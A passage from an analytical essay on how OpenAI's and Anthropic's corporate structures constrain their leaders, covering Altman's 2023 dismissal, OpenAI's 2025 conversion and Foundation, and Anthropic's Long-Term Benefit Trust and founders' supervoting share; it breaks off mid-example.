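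The cap meant giving up real profit, though only profit that nobody could count on in 2019. Most of the cost fell on investors and on employees with stakes. Altman held no shares, so he lost no money. The cap also helped OpenAI raise capital while reassuring donors and idealistic recruits that it had not abandoned its mission, and a limit as high as 100 times their investment was unlikely to put off many investors. Because an ambitious founder with no interest in the public good could easily have agreed to the cap, it is weak evidence of sincerity, although it could have been worth hundreds of billions of dollars to the nonprofit.

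The change to the cap is more informative, because OpenAI made it when success looked much more likely. Altman had already told Microsoft in February 2021, during talks about a new investment, that his preference was "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". Somebody who believed the lesser-evil claim could defend the change by arguing that OpenAI had to stay ahead of less careful rivals, that this took $10 billion, and that giving up some of the nonprofit's distant profits was therefore justified. But that argument would justify almost any concession to an investor. OpenAI also advertised the cap and kept quiet about the increase, which suggests that it valued the cap partly for the good impression it made.

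No one outside the nonprofit had a reason to defend the cap either. An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 lists "Major Decisions" that needed the consent of investors who had contributed a majority of the money. Microsoft had contributed 85%, so it could block a change to the company's structure, but it had no reason to block one that raised its own return.

### What the nonprofit's board could decide

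On paper, the nonprofit's board had much more power than the directors of most start-ups. It controlled OpenAI LP, and investors had no seats on the board. Under bylaws from 2016, a majority of the directors could add or remove members, so the board answered only to itself. It could dismiss the chief executive without asking Microsoft or anyone else, as Confino (2023) explained in *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*.

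The board also had rules to guard against its members' financial self-interest. Only a minority could hold stakes in OpenAI LP at one time, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including on payouts. Investors and employees signed agreements that OpenAI's charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake as a result. The board would decide when OpenAI had achieved AGI, and The Economist reported that Microsoft's licence covered only pre-AGI technology. Musk's lawyer said at the trial that the 2023 agreement had extended Microsoft's access to include AGI.

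In March 2019, OpenAI said that, to avoid a dangerous race, it was willing to merge with another organisation that shared its values, even if investors got nothing. But the memo written three months later listed mergers among the "Major Decisions" that needed Microsoft's consent. Microsoft, the investor with the most to lose from such a merger, could therefore have stopped the board from going ahead with it.

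Altman presented the board's power over him as a safeguard. *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* (Guest and Meaker, 2023) quotes him telling Bloomberg in June 2023, "The board can fire me, I think that's important." On 10 November, Smith praised OpenAI's nonprofit structure at a conference in Paris, comparing it favourably with a company controlled by one person.

### The dismissal and return of Altman

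A week later, on Friday 17 November, the six-member board dismissed Altman. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, voted for the dismissal with three outside directors: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They also removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, from the board, and he resigned hours later.

In its public statement, the board said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". Former directors have since testified to a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty and his resistance to their oversight, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. In one example from the court filings, Toner and McCauley learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from screenshots on social media. Altman replied that the board had been discussing a chat product for months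 and that ChatGPT was a "research preview" of existing technology, but accepted that he had probably not emailed the directors about the release.

The directors had barely prepared for the reaction. They gave Mira Murati, the chief technology officer and their choice as interim chief executive, less than a day's notice, and Microsoft learned of the decision 10 to 15 minutes before Altman did. By Saturday evening, Microsoft had drawn up papers for a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and his colleagues. On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, and Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire the departing team.

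By Monday, the vast majority of OpenAI's roughly 700 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned. Sutskever had changed sides and signed it too. According to Luciano-Adams, Toner later testified that Microsoft's offer made the threat more credible and led the directors to rethink how best to serve the nonprofit's mission. If nearly everyone left, the nonprofit would control a company that could no longer do much.

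On Tuesday night, OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a technology executive, joined as chair, along with Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back, and Altman agreed to an investigation into the events behind his dismissal.

### Legal control without practical control

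The nonprofit's power to dismiss Altman was legally real, since nobody went to court to overturn the decision. But the board could not make the staff work for his successor. If the doctors at a nonprofit hospital resign, the nonprofit still has the building and equipment and can try to hire others. OpenAI depended on a few hundred specialists whom any competitor would have hired, and on Microsoft, an investor that supplied its computing power and held an exclusive licence to its technology. Microsoft could have carried on much of the work if it had hired those specialists.

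Microsoft influenced the choice of the new directors, although it had no seat on the board. Altman texted Nadella to ask whether candidates were acceptable, and Nadella rejected two, Diane Greene and Bing Gordon. At the trial, Nadella said that he had objected because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors, that Altman and others at OpenAI had sought his views, and that the board could have ignored his views. Taylor testified that the outgoing board had technically appointed the new one. Both statements are probably true, but the board could not easily have ignored Nadella when OpenAI was about to lose nearly all its staff.

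Scientific American's *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* concluded that the nonprofit had proved "entirely beholden to ruthless capitalism". One badly managed dismissal is too little evidence for that conclusion. The directors gave almost no reasons in public, and Nadella said he couldn't get a straight answer from them in private either. Directors who had lined up a successor, briefed senior staff and published examples of the conduct they objected to might have kept enough employees to succeed. The episode does show that a board can lose within five days even when it has every legal right it needs.

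### What the employees stood to lose

Many of the people who signed the letter had a lot of money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion, a figure Asplund also uses in *OpenAI governance by force*. OpenAI was not publicly traded, so employees had few other chances to sell their shares. The dismissal put the sale in doubt, and it went ahead only in early 2024, after Altman had returned.

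Suppose an engineer had vested shares worth $3 million at the sale price and planned to sell a third of them. If OpenAI fell apart, the engineer would lose the $1 million in cash and probably most of the other $2 million. Altman's return was the simplest way to save both. An engineer who cared only about the mission might have signed too, after concluding that the directors were about to destroy the organisation. So we can infer very little about someone's motives from their signature.

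Microsoft's offer also meant that employees could threaten to resign without giving up most of what they hoped to earn. Nadella confirmed in a deposition that absorbing the team would have cost roughly $25 billion, including enough to match the employees' pay and unvested equity. Divided among 700 people, that is about $36 million each, although the actual amounts would have varied widely.

The resignations on the first night are better evidence of loyalty, because they came two days before Microsoft announced its offer. Brockman, the head of research Jakub Pachocki and a few other researchers left that Friday, and Scott wrote over the weekend that a "whole horde" of others had promised to follow. Those who resigned may have guessed that Altman would soon have a well-funded new company, but they had no guarantee. But loyalty to Altman is different from commitment to OpenAI's mission. The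 employees' contracts ranked that mission above their financial interests, and the board believed it was defending the mission.

### What the episode says about Altman

Altman had no shares to protect, so the fight for his job is hardly evidence of greed. It is consistent with a wish for power, but also with a sincere belief in the lesser-evil claim. Someone convinced that OpenAI was the careful developer, and that it would collapse or be absorbed into Microsoft without him, would have tried to return.

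Altman did make concessions. Smith warned him that Summers, whom he called "so mercurial", would be deciding his future, and Altman said he would accept that. He also gave up his board seat. But he had told the public that the board's ability to fire him was important, and when the board used it, he negotiated with the company's largest investor over replacing the board. "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad," the philosopher Toby Ord told Guest and Meaker. Altman may have meant what he said in June and changed his mind once he thought the directors were making a terrible mistake. But such a safeguard is useful only if it still works when the chief executive disagrees with the decision.

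The directors' complaints about Altman's honesty bear more directly on his sincerity, because people who rely on the lesser-evil claim are asking others to trust them about risks that outsiders can't check. The law firm WilmerHale investigated for the new board, and OpenAI announced the result in March 2024, when it also returned Altman to the board. The firm found that the old directors had acted within their discretion after losing trust in Altman, but that his conduct had not required his removal. It also found that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not led to the decision. These findings did not establish that Altman had been candid. OpenAI published only a summary, and the directors who oversaw the investigation had gained their seats through the settlement that brought him back.

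## OpenAI's conversion into a public benefit corporation

Altman had been considering a new structure for OpenAI since his brief dismissal in November 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI scuttles for-profit transformation* (2025). The cost of building and running ChatGPT was also rising quickly. By autumn 2024, news outlets were reporting that OpenAI planned to turn its for-profit arm into a PBC outside the nonprofit's control, and that Altman might receive about 7% of it. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October 2024.

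A charity has no shareholders to object if its directors give its business away or sell it for too little. In the United States, state attorneys general can object instead. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes Jennings, the state's attorney general, as the representative of the nonprofit's beneficiaries, "all of humanity". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also had authority because OpenAI holds charitable assets and does business in California.

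### The plan to end nonprofit control

Under the plan OpenAI (2024) published on 27 December, a new PBC with ordinary shares would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would exchange its interest in the for-profit arm for some of those shares, at a value set by independent financial advisers. It would also hire staff to do charitable work in health care, education and science. The plan would have made the nonprofit one of the richest charities in history, but with no more say over OpenAI than any other minority shareholder.

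OpenAI converted mainly to raise money. In 2019 it had estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion, but by 2024 large companies were putting hundreds of billions into AI. OpenAI wrote that investors wanted to back it but, at that scale, needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness." It also complained that the existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of the people financing its work. In 2019 OpenAI had presented this restriction as a safeguard, and investors had signed agreements accepting it.

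The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024) reports that Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's work on AI policy, saw "red flags" in the plan. Brundage worried that a well-funded nonprofit doing good works elsewhere would leave the PBC free to become a "normal company". Goldman (2025) reported that in April 2025 more than 30 experts, including nine former OpenAI employees, asked the two attorneys general to intervene. A group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta the same month. These critics all objected that money would not make up for a loss of control over OpenAI. A charity with $30 billion could fund a great deal of medical research and still be unable to stop OpenAI from releasing a dangerous model.

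### The reversal of May 2025

On 5 May 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Taylor, the board's chair, wrote that the board made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and holding a "constructive dialogue" with the two attorneys general. Jennings's office said that OpenAI had proposed to remove the nonprofit from overseeing the business, and changed course after "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta.

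The conversion removed OpenAI's profit cap. Altman told employees that the cap had made sense when one AGI project looked likely to dominate, but not in a world of many great AGI companies. The idea seems to be that a dominant company could earn enormous profits, and a cap would keep investors from getting all of them, whereas competition would hold profits down anyway. But if competition kept profits below the cap, the cap would cost investors nothing, and they would have little reason to object to it. Investors did object, so presumably some of them thought OpenAI might earn more than the cap allowed. Altman also said that Anthropic and xAI, Musk's AI company, were PBCs, although xAI had already dropped that status.

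Ten days later, OpenAI sent Bonta a fuller defence, its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), which is close to a legal version of the lesser-evil claim. The response warns that AGI could end up with a few people and companies with no charitable mission. It notes that xAI had raised $12 billion, and that Meta and Google planned to spend $65 billion and $75 billion respectively. It adds that many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because OpenAI could not offer "traditional and easy-to-understand equity interests", and that those who did invest had done so on condition that the structure change.

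This is good evidence that OpenAI needed to offer ordinary shares, but it does not show that OpenAI needed to end nonprofit control. The investment company SoftBank had committed up to $30 billion, and Altman said it reaffirmed the commitment after the reversal, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures as public benefit corporation under non-profit control* (2025). Other investors may have been less accommodating, and SoftBank may have preferred the December plan. Still, the most important new investor was willing to tolerate nonprofit control once the profit caps were being removed. The need for capital therefore explains the removal of the caps much better than the attempt to end nonprofit control.

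### Who can appoint, remove and overrule

OpenAI completed the conversion on 28 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation received 26% of OpenAI Group, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

The Foundation holds a separate class of stock, Class N, which gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself, issue more Class N stock or, with some exceptions, create other shares that can vote on directors.

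The other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), which the former OpenAI employee Page Hedley wrote with three legal advocates, warns that investors could use this power against directors who take the mission too seriously. If each share carries one vote and the Foundation votes against the removal, about nine-tenths of the remaining shares would have to support it. The Foundation would then choose the replacement. But if OpenAI issues new shares to raise money, the Foundation's percentage will fall and removing a director will become easier.

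The two states imposed about 20 conditions before they agreed not to object, and the most important concern safety. On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, whereas directors of an ordinary PBC must balance the two. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to a model or halt its release, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and see its papers.

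Other conditions make the structure easier to monitor. The company must report publicly on its mission at least once a year, and its senior staff must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter. The Foundation must give that office 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or to any material reduction in its Class N rights. The notice requirement does not give the office a veto, but the attorneys general could use the time to go to court. The agreement with California also lets the Foundation's board decide whether to give up the Class N stock. The power to end nonprofit control therefore lies mostly with the Foundation's directors, whom two state attorneys general monitor.

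At the conversion, Altman and every other Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The states required a second Foundation director to leave the company's board within a year. Not For Private Gain points out that the mission-only rule does not clearly cover lobbying. Suppose the company's directors lobbied against a safety law because it would cost too much. If they gave cost too much weight, the Foundation could dismiss them, but nearly all the Foundation directors would be voting on their own dismissal.

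Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that nonprofit control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. This goes a little too far, since the nonprofit's board did dismiss Altman in 2023. But most of that board's members were willing to defy the chief executive, and they still failed to keep him out. The committee's power over releases might be easier to use, because hundreds of employees would be unlikely to threaten to leave over a three-month delay to one model. The extent of that power is hard to judge from outside, because the agreement with California refers to a board resolution of 15 September 2024 that OpenAI had not published when Not For Private Gain was written.

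The nonprofit also has less authority than it had under the previous structure. It had managed the whole business, and its mission outranked profit in every decision, not only those about safety. OpenAI had also said that it reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern. Not For Private Gain called the loss of this arrangement "poignant", since OpenAI had set up a business in 2019 only to fund its pursuit of AGI. The coalition still judged the result a substantial improvement on the December plan. It was pleased that the company had to adopt OpenAI's charter, which includes a promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that is close to AGI and to help it instead. However, that promise is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, so it may not be legally binding.

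### What the nonprofit received in exchange for its claim

Before the conversion, the nonprofit had a small capped stake and a right to everything left over once investors had reached their caps. It now has ordinary shares, which rise and fall with everybody else's. OpenAI never published the full terms of the old claim, so nobody outside the company can calculate exactly what the nonprofit gave up. The 2023 terms that emerged at the Musk trial do allow a rough comparison.

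Under those terms, investors were due about $269 billion and the nonprofit about $6 billion, and the nonprofit got everything after that. Suppose that OpenAI pays out nothing until 2035 and then pays out its entire value, that nobody invested after 2023, and that the Foundation still owns 26%.

| OpenAI's value in 2035 | Old claim, fixed caps | Old claim, caps rising 20% a year from 2025 | 26% of ordinary shares |
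|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $731 billion | At most $6 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.7 trillion | $3.3 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

OpenAI had advertised the fixed caps, but the rising caps are closer to what it had agreed with investors. Compared with the rising caps, ordinary shares leave the Foundation about $254 billion better off if OpenAI is worth $1 trillion, and about $2 trillion worse off if it is worth $5 trillion. The shares and the old claim are worth the same at about $2.25 trillion. This comparison overstates the old claim, because investors who joined after 2023 would also have been paid before the nonprofit. On the other hand, OpenAI will probably issue new shares before 2035, which would shrink the Foundation's 26% stake.

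If OpenAI were worth $5 trillion, most of what the nonprofit gave up in the conversion would go to investors and employees. Microsoft's 27% stake would be worth $1.35 trillion, whereas its capped return would have been about $570 billion.

The Foundation also received a warrant, which gives it a right to more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. This requires growth of about 17% a year. The conversion valued OpenAI at $500 billion, but reaching $5 trillion would probably not be enough, because new shares would add to the company's value without raising the price of each share. Not For Private Gain warned that the warrant would give the Foundation a reason to favour speed over caution. This seems a smaller problem under the terms OpenAI has described, because the payment depends on the share price at the end of the 15 years, so reaching the target early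 earns nothing extra. But the Foundation would still lose if caution made the company permanently less valuable.

Whether the exchange was fair depends on how likely one thinks a huge success is. If $1 trillion and $5 trillion were the only possible outcomes, the old claim with rising caps would be worth more on average as long as the $5 trillion outcome had at least an 11% chance. People who expected AI to transform the economy would probably have put the chance higher. So OpenAI's leaders accepted terms that look worst for the charity if AI transforms the economy, as they said they were working to make happen.

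One reasonable reply is that a charity that owns one very risky asset may sensibly prefer a smaller but surer sum. It may also need the money early, and Taylor stressed that the Foundation now had access to major resources "before AGI arrives". If AI is going to put people out of work or make cyberattacks easier, money to deal with these problems is more useful beforehand than after every investor has been paid. This is a good argument, but it depends on the Foundation spending the money early.

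### What the outside pressure reveals

OpenAI's leaders published a plan to end nonprofit control and dropped it only after two state officials pressed them to. They also needed a new structure quickly because investors had made their funding conditional on one, and keeping the nonprofit in control may have been easier than a long fight with both states. A leader who cared only about money would have given way too, so accepting nonprofit control is little evidence of sincerity. Nonprofit control may still protect the public, whatever the leaders' motives are.

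The financial terms also seem to have improved under scrutiny. In January 2025, the Financial Times reported that the nonprofit might receive shares worth about $30 billion. Not For Private Gain calculates that this was between 9% and 19% of OpenAI, depending on the valuation used. The nonprofit ended up with 26%. Jennings had made fair financial treatment of the nonprofit one of her three aims and had hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse the deal. The states may not be responsible for the whole increase, because figures from early negotiations are often low and the nonprofit's own advisers might have pushed for more anyway.

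The December plan is harder to interpret than its abandonment. Someone who believed the lesser-evil claim and thought the nonprofit's board had nearly destroyed OpenAI in 2023 might well have wanted to end that board's control. But they could have proposed a more competent board with the same powers, or transferred those powers to another body with no financial interest in the company. The published plan did neither. It would have left OpenAI with no overseer that put the mission first, only 18 months after Altman had said publicly that it was important that the board could fire him. That counts against him and the directors who backed the plan, though only moderately, because they may have persuaded themselves that the safeguard was dangerous.

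Nonprofit control can also suit a company's existing leaders. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a hostile takeover by Musk. Directors who sit on both boards can use such rights to keep out unwelcome shareholders as well as to protect the mission.

### The Foundation's money in its first year

At the end of 2025, the Foundation's stake in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It consisted of $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, presumably including the warrant. The Foundation gave away about $41 million that year, or roughly $1 for every $4,000 of this stake.

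Nearly all of that was a single $40.5 million round of grants for 208 community nonprofits. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) described it as OpenAI's largest outside philanthropic commitment up to then. The OpenAI nonprofit's 2024 tax filing shows about $7.6 million in grants and one employee.

It would be unfair to read much into the 2025 ratio, because the Foundation had held its new shares for only two months and could not spend them like cash. Giving in 2026 is a better test. Fortune (2026) reported that the Foundation pledged $1 billion in March, which Inside Philanthropy (2026) describes as Taylor's aim for the year. The money would go to medical research, the economic effects of AI, AI resilience (work on reducing AI's risks) and community programmes. The $1 billion would be only 0.6% of what the Foundation owned at the start of the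 year. The Foundation has also committed $25 billion to health and AI resilience, but Taylor's announcement gave no timetable. At $1 billion a year, spending the $25 billion would take 25 years, and AGI may arrive long before then.

The Foundation started a programme on Alzheimer's disease in April and added $9.5 million to its community grants in June. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million in September for scientific datasets that researchers can share. In October, *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) named 163 nonprofits that would share $50 million. The June, September and October commitments total about $185 million, several times the 2025 figure. The grants look useful, and the October recipients do not have to use OpenAI's products. But the grants also bring OpenAI good publicity in 35 states while it is trying to win the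 trust of the public and legislators, so an insincere company might have made many of them too.

American law usually requires a private foundation to distribute about 5% of its investment assets each year, which would be more than $8 billion on assets of $167 billion. Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* that the OpenAI Foundation avoids this requirement because it is still legally a public charity, despite its new name. It can therefore keep almost all of its wealth in OpenAI shares for as long as its directors like. This may be good for the charity if the shares keep rising, and it also helps the company, because a large shareholder that rarely sells helps support the share price.

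The Foundation's independence remains in doubt. Its staff includes Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's co-founders. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that OpenAI did not respond when asked what safeguards, if any, protect the Foundation's independence. Orson Aguilar, a leader of a coalition that opposed the restructuring, asked in The Chronicle of Philanthropy whether it was a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". OpenAI had also subpoenaed nonprofit critics during litigation over the restructuring, although it is a charity's subsidiary. The Foundation could show that it is a true foundation by funding research that might embarrass OpenAI, such as independent tests of OpenAI's models for dangerous behaviour.

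### The postponed stock market listing

In June 2026, OpenAI confidentially filed draft papers for a stock market listing but said it had not decided when to list. In September, Altman said the company would not list that year and gave safety as the reason.

The reason is plausible, because a listed company's share price would fall if it delayed an important model, and shareholders and employees would see the loss the same day. Staying private makes such a delay less painful. But the conditions of October 2025 already forbid OpenAI's directors to consider shareholders' finances when they make decisions about safety. If Altman thinks a listing would make OpenAI less safe, he must doubt that this rule would withstand pressure from the market. That doubt is reasonable, but it also applies to pressure from private investors.

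Market conditions are another possible explanation. Anthropic listed in November, so a leading AI company could still go public that autumn, but OpenAI was in a weaker position. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, and that its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below internal projections. Most of this came after Altman's announcement, so it doesn't show what OpenAI expected in September, although executives often see a slowdown coming before the public does. If OpenAI expected disappointing results, it had good reason to wait, especially with a faster-growing competitor about to seek money from the same investors.

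Altman also gave up little by postponing the listing. Employees and investors had to wait longer for an easy way to sell their shares, and so did the Foundation, which needs cash for its grants, but Altman held no shares. OpenAI can revive the listing whenever it likes. Postponing it also let the company avoid publishing the detailed accounts and risk disclosures that Anthropic had to provide, and did not by itself delay any model. If OpenAI lists as soon as its growth recovers, without having solved the safety problem Altman had in mind, the commercial explanation will look much more plausible than the safety one. If it stays private through a year of strong growth and high share prices, that would be a real sacrifice for its investors and better evidence that he meant what he said.

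## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and the founders' controlling share

OpenAI began under a nonprofit's control and has gradually weakened that control. Anthropic, by contrast, began as a company with investors and promised that people with no financial stake in it would one day choose most of its directors. Its 2021 funding documents included a first version of this promise, a "Long-Term Benefit Committee". In 2023, after lawyers had looked for flaws in the plan, Anthropic announced a revised version, the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

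### How the Trust works

In an ordinary trust, trustees manage property for particular people, who can sue if the trustees neglect it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a "purpose trust", a form that Delaware law allows. Its trustees hold Anthropic's Class T stock to serve a purpose rather than named people. That purpose is the same as the public benefit in the company's charter.

Class T stock is valuable only because its holder can elect directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, says the Trust would at first elect one of Anthropic's five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. Anthropic said the Trust would elect a majority within four years in any event. The trustees would also receive advance notice of certain major decisions.

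The five trustees serve one-year terms. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year of searching and interviewing. Since then the trustees have elected their own successors, but they must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive before appointing a new trustee. They can ask Anthropic for any information they reasonably need, though Anthropic can withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' confidential data.

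Anthropic argued for the Trust mainly on behalf of people who have no dealings with the company. Customers, suppliers and staff can bargain with Anthropic over price and terms, but someone harmed by an AI-assisted attack has no contract to negotiate, and stockholders have little financial reason to speak for that person. Anthropic wanted the trustees to focus on extreme events rather than everyday business, for instance by making sure that managers check new models for catastrophic risks even when this means reaching the market second.

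Morley and colleagues add a reason close to the lesser-evil claim. The founders thought Anthropic could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and sales, so they wanted a structure that committed the company to safety and still let investors make money. Morley and his two colleagues designed the Trust as Anthropic's outside lawyers, so this is the company's own account of its motives.

The founders gave up very little by making the promise in 2021. The committee was not due to elect anybody until 2023, and the plan would have appealed to recruits and investors who cared about safety. The promise became a large sacrifice only when Anthropic grew and its board seats became some of the most powerful in business.

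### Could shareholders abolish it?

Anthropic called the Trust an experiment and left several ways to change it. The trustees could make changes with the stockholders' agreement. They could also make changes with the board's agreement until the Trust had elected most of the directors. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a "failsafe" and said the required supermajority would grow as the Trust gained power.

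Anthropic did not say how large a supermajority was needed to abolish the Trust, and the online post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* made this its main objection. If, for example, the threshold was 75% and the founders and four big investors owned 80% of the shares, that small group could easily abolish the Trust. If the threshold was 95%, abolition would be almost impossible. Anthropic's description fitted both cases, so outsiders could not tell whether the trustees had real power or served only as long as the investors allowed.

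A second worry was about a clause that lets the company and groups of long-standing stockholders enforce the trust agreement. A follow-up post from 2024, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, mostly withdrew this objection after someone independent explained that such clauses are normal in Delaware and matter only if trustees break the rules. But the clause still gives members of the public no standing to sue trustees they think are neglecting humanity's long-term benefit.

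The company's charter protected the Trust fairly well. In 2024, changing the charter's rules on Class T stock required the approval of at least 75% of the board and a large share of the stockholder vote. On a seven-member board that means six directors, so any two could block a change. On 7 October 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), reported that the latest charter gave other shareholders no way to override the Trust. Even converting the Trust's stock into ordinary shares required the Trust's consent. Any means of abolishing the Trust therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was still secret.

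Anthropic made the agreement public on 26 October 2026, when it filed it with its listing documents, together with the founders' agreement (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). It did so three years after announcing the Trust and about three weeks before selling shares to the public. A company that lists its shares has to disclose its important contracts, so the timing suggests that Anthropic published the agreement because of the listing and not because critics had asked for it. A company that wanted outsiders to rely on the Trust could have published the threshold in 2023 without harming itself, unless the number was embarrassing or investors objected.

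### Slow to fill its seats

The first trustees were Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation, a research institute; Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action; Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center; and Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures US. By October 2026 only Shah, the chair, remained. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the other trustees then as Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had joined in January but was no longer a trustee by October.

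The four are distinguished, but unlike Christiano, none of them made a career in AI safety research. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the Trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That seems right, and it isn't necessarily a criticism. The trustees' main job is to choose directors, and a former central banker may be good at resisting people who want an easy answer. But trustees who cannot judge for themselves how dangerous a model is will depend on the company to tell them.

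The Trust was also slow to use its main power, appointing directors. In 2024 it had not filled a departed director's seat, according to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. Its later choices have mostly been business leaders: the software entrepreneur Jay Kreps, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, the former White House official Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. Narasimhan joined in April 2026, about a year before the deadline, and gave the Trust's directors a majority on the board for the first time.

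The Trust's majority lasted about a month. Kreps resigned in May, presumably because of a conflict of interest, and on 7 October loops found his seat still vacant. Of the six remaining directors, the Trust had chosen three, the common shareholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and the preferred shareholders had elected Yasmin Razavi. If the board split evenly, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break the tie unless he had a conflict of interest in the vote.

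In September, The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic was asking shareholders to give its founders voting control over most corporate matters. The Trust had no majority on the board while Anthropic was preparing this change. The Trust's three directors may well have supported it. Only the trustees could fill the empty seat, so the founders probably weren't keeping it vacant. But trustees who saw themselves as a check on the founders would surely have treated the vacancy as urgent.

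### What the founders gained at the listing

Anthropic listed with five classes of share.

| Class | Holder | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The Trust (one share) | None | Elects and removes four of seven directors |
| F | A company belonging to the seven founders (one share) | None | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other three directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | None | Only on certain limited matters |
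| A | The public, founders and employees | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |

The founders' single Class F share carries 50.1% of the vote, so their candidate would win even if every Class A shareholder voted against them. Issuing more shares doesn't change this. Anthropic calls the structure "novel" on the first page of its prospectus and later warns that Class A votes will generally not affect the result.

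The Class F share greatly changed the founders' position. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* pointed out that they had also divided their holdings almost equally, which left each with a modest stake. Lichtenberg puts each founder's holding at about 240 million Class A shares. Together they hold roughly a tenth of the company, so in an ordinary company outside shareholders could easily have outvoted them.

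The founders also gained control of a board seat meant for investors. Anthropic created the seat in 2023 for its newer investors to elect, so that the board would hear their views directly "into the future". Since the listing, the founders' votes have decided the elections for all three seats that the Trust does not fill.

Seven founders jointly control the Class F share: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. A majority of those who remain decides how to vote it. If they can't agree, the share's votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes, which in effect leaves the decision to the public. Suppose one founder has left and the other six split three against three over a proposal that 70% of Class A votes support. The Class F share then adds 35 percentage points to the 35 from Class A, and the proposal passes with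 70%.

The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. After that, ordinary shareholders will elect the three directors. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will then divide into three groups that serve three-year terms, so only about a third of its members will face election in any year. Companies used to adopt this arrangement to deter hostile takeovers.

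These terms did not change when Anthropic went public. *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026), based on a review of the documents after Anthropic set its share price on 18 November, describes the same division of seats and the same 50.1%.

### If the Trust wanted to replace a director

Suppose an Anthropic director called Moreau supports a plan to release a new model quickly. The trustees think the model is dangerous and want to replace her, but the founders want her to stay.

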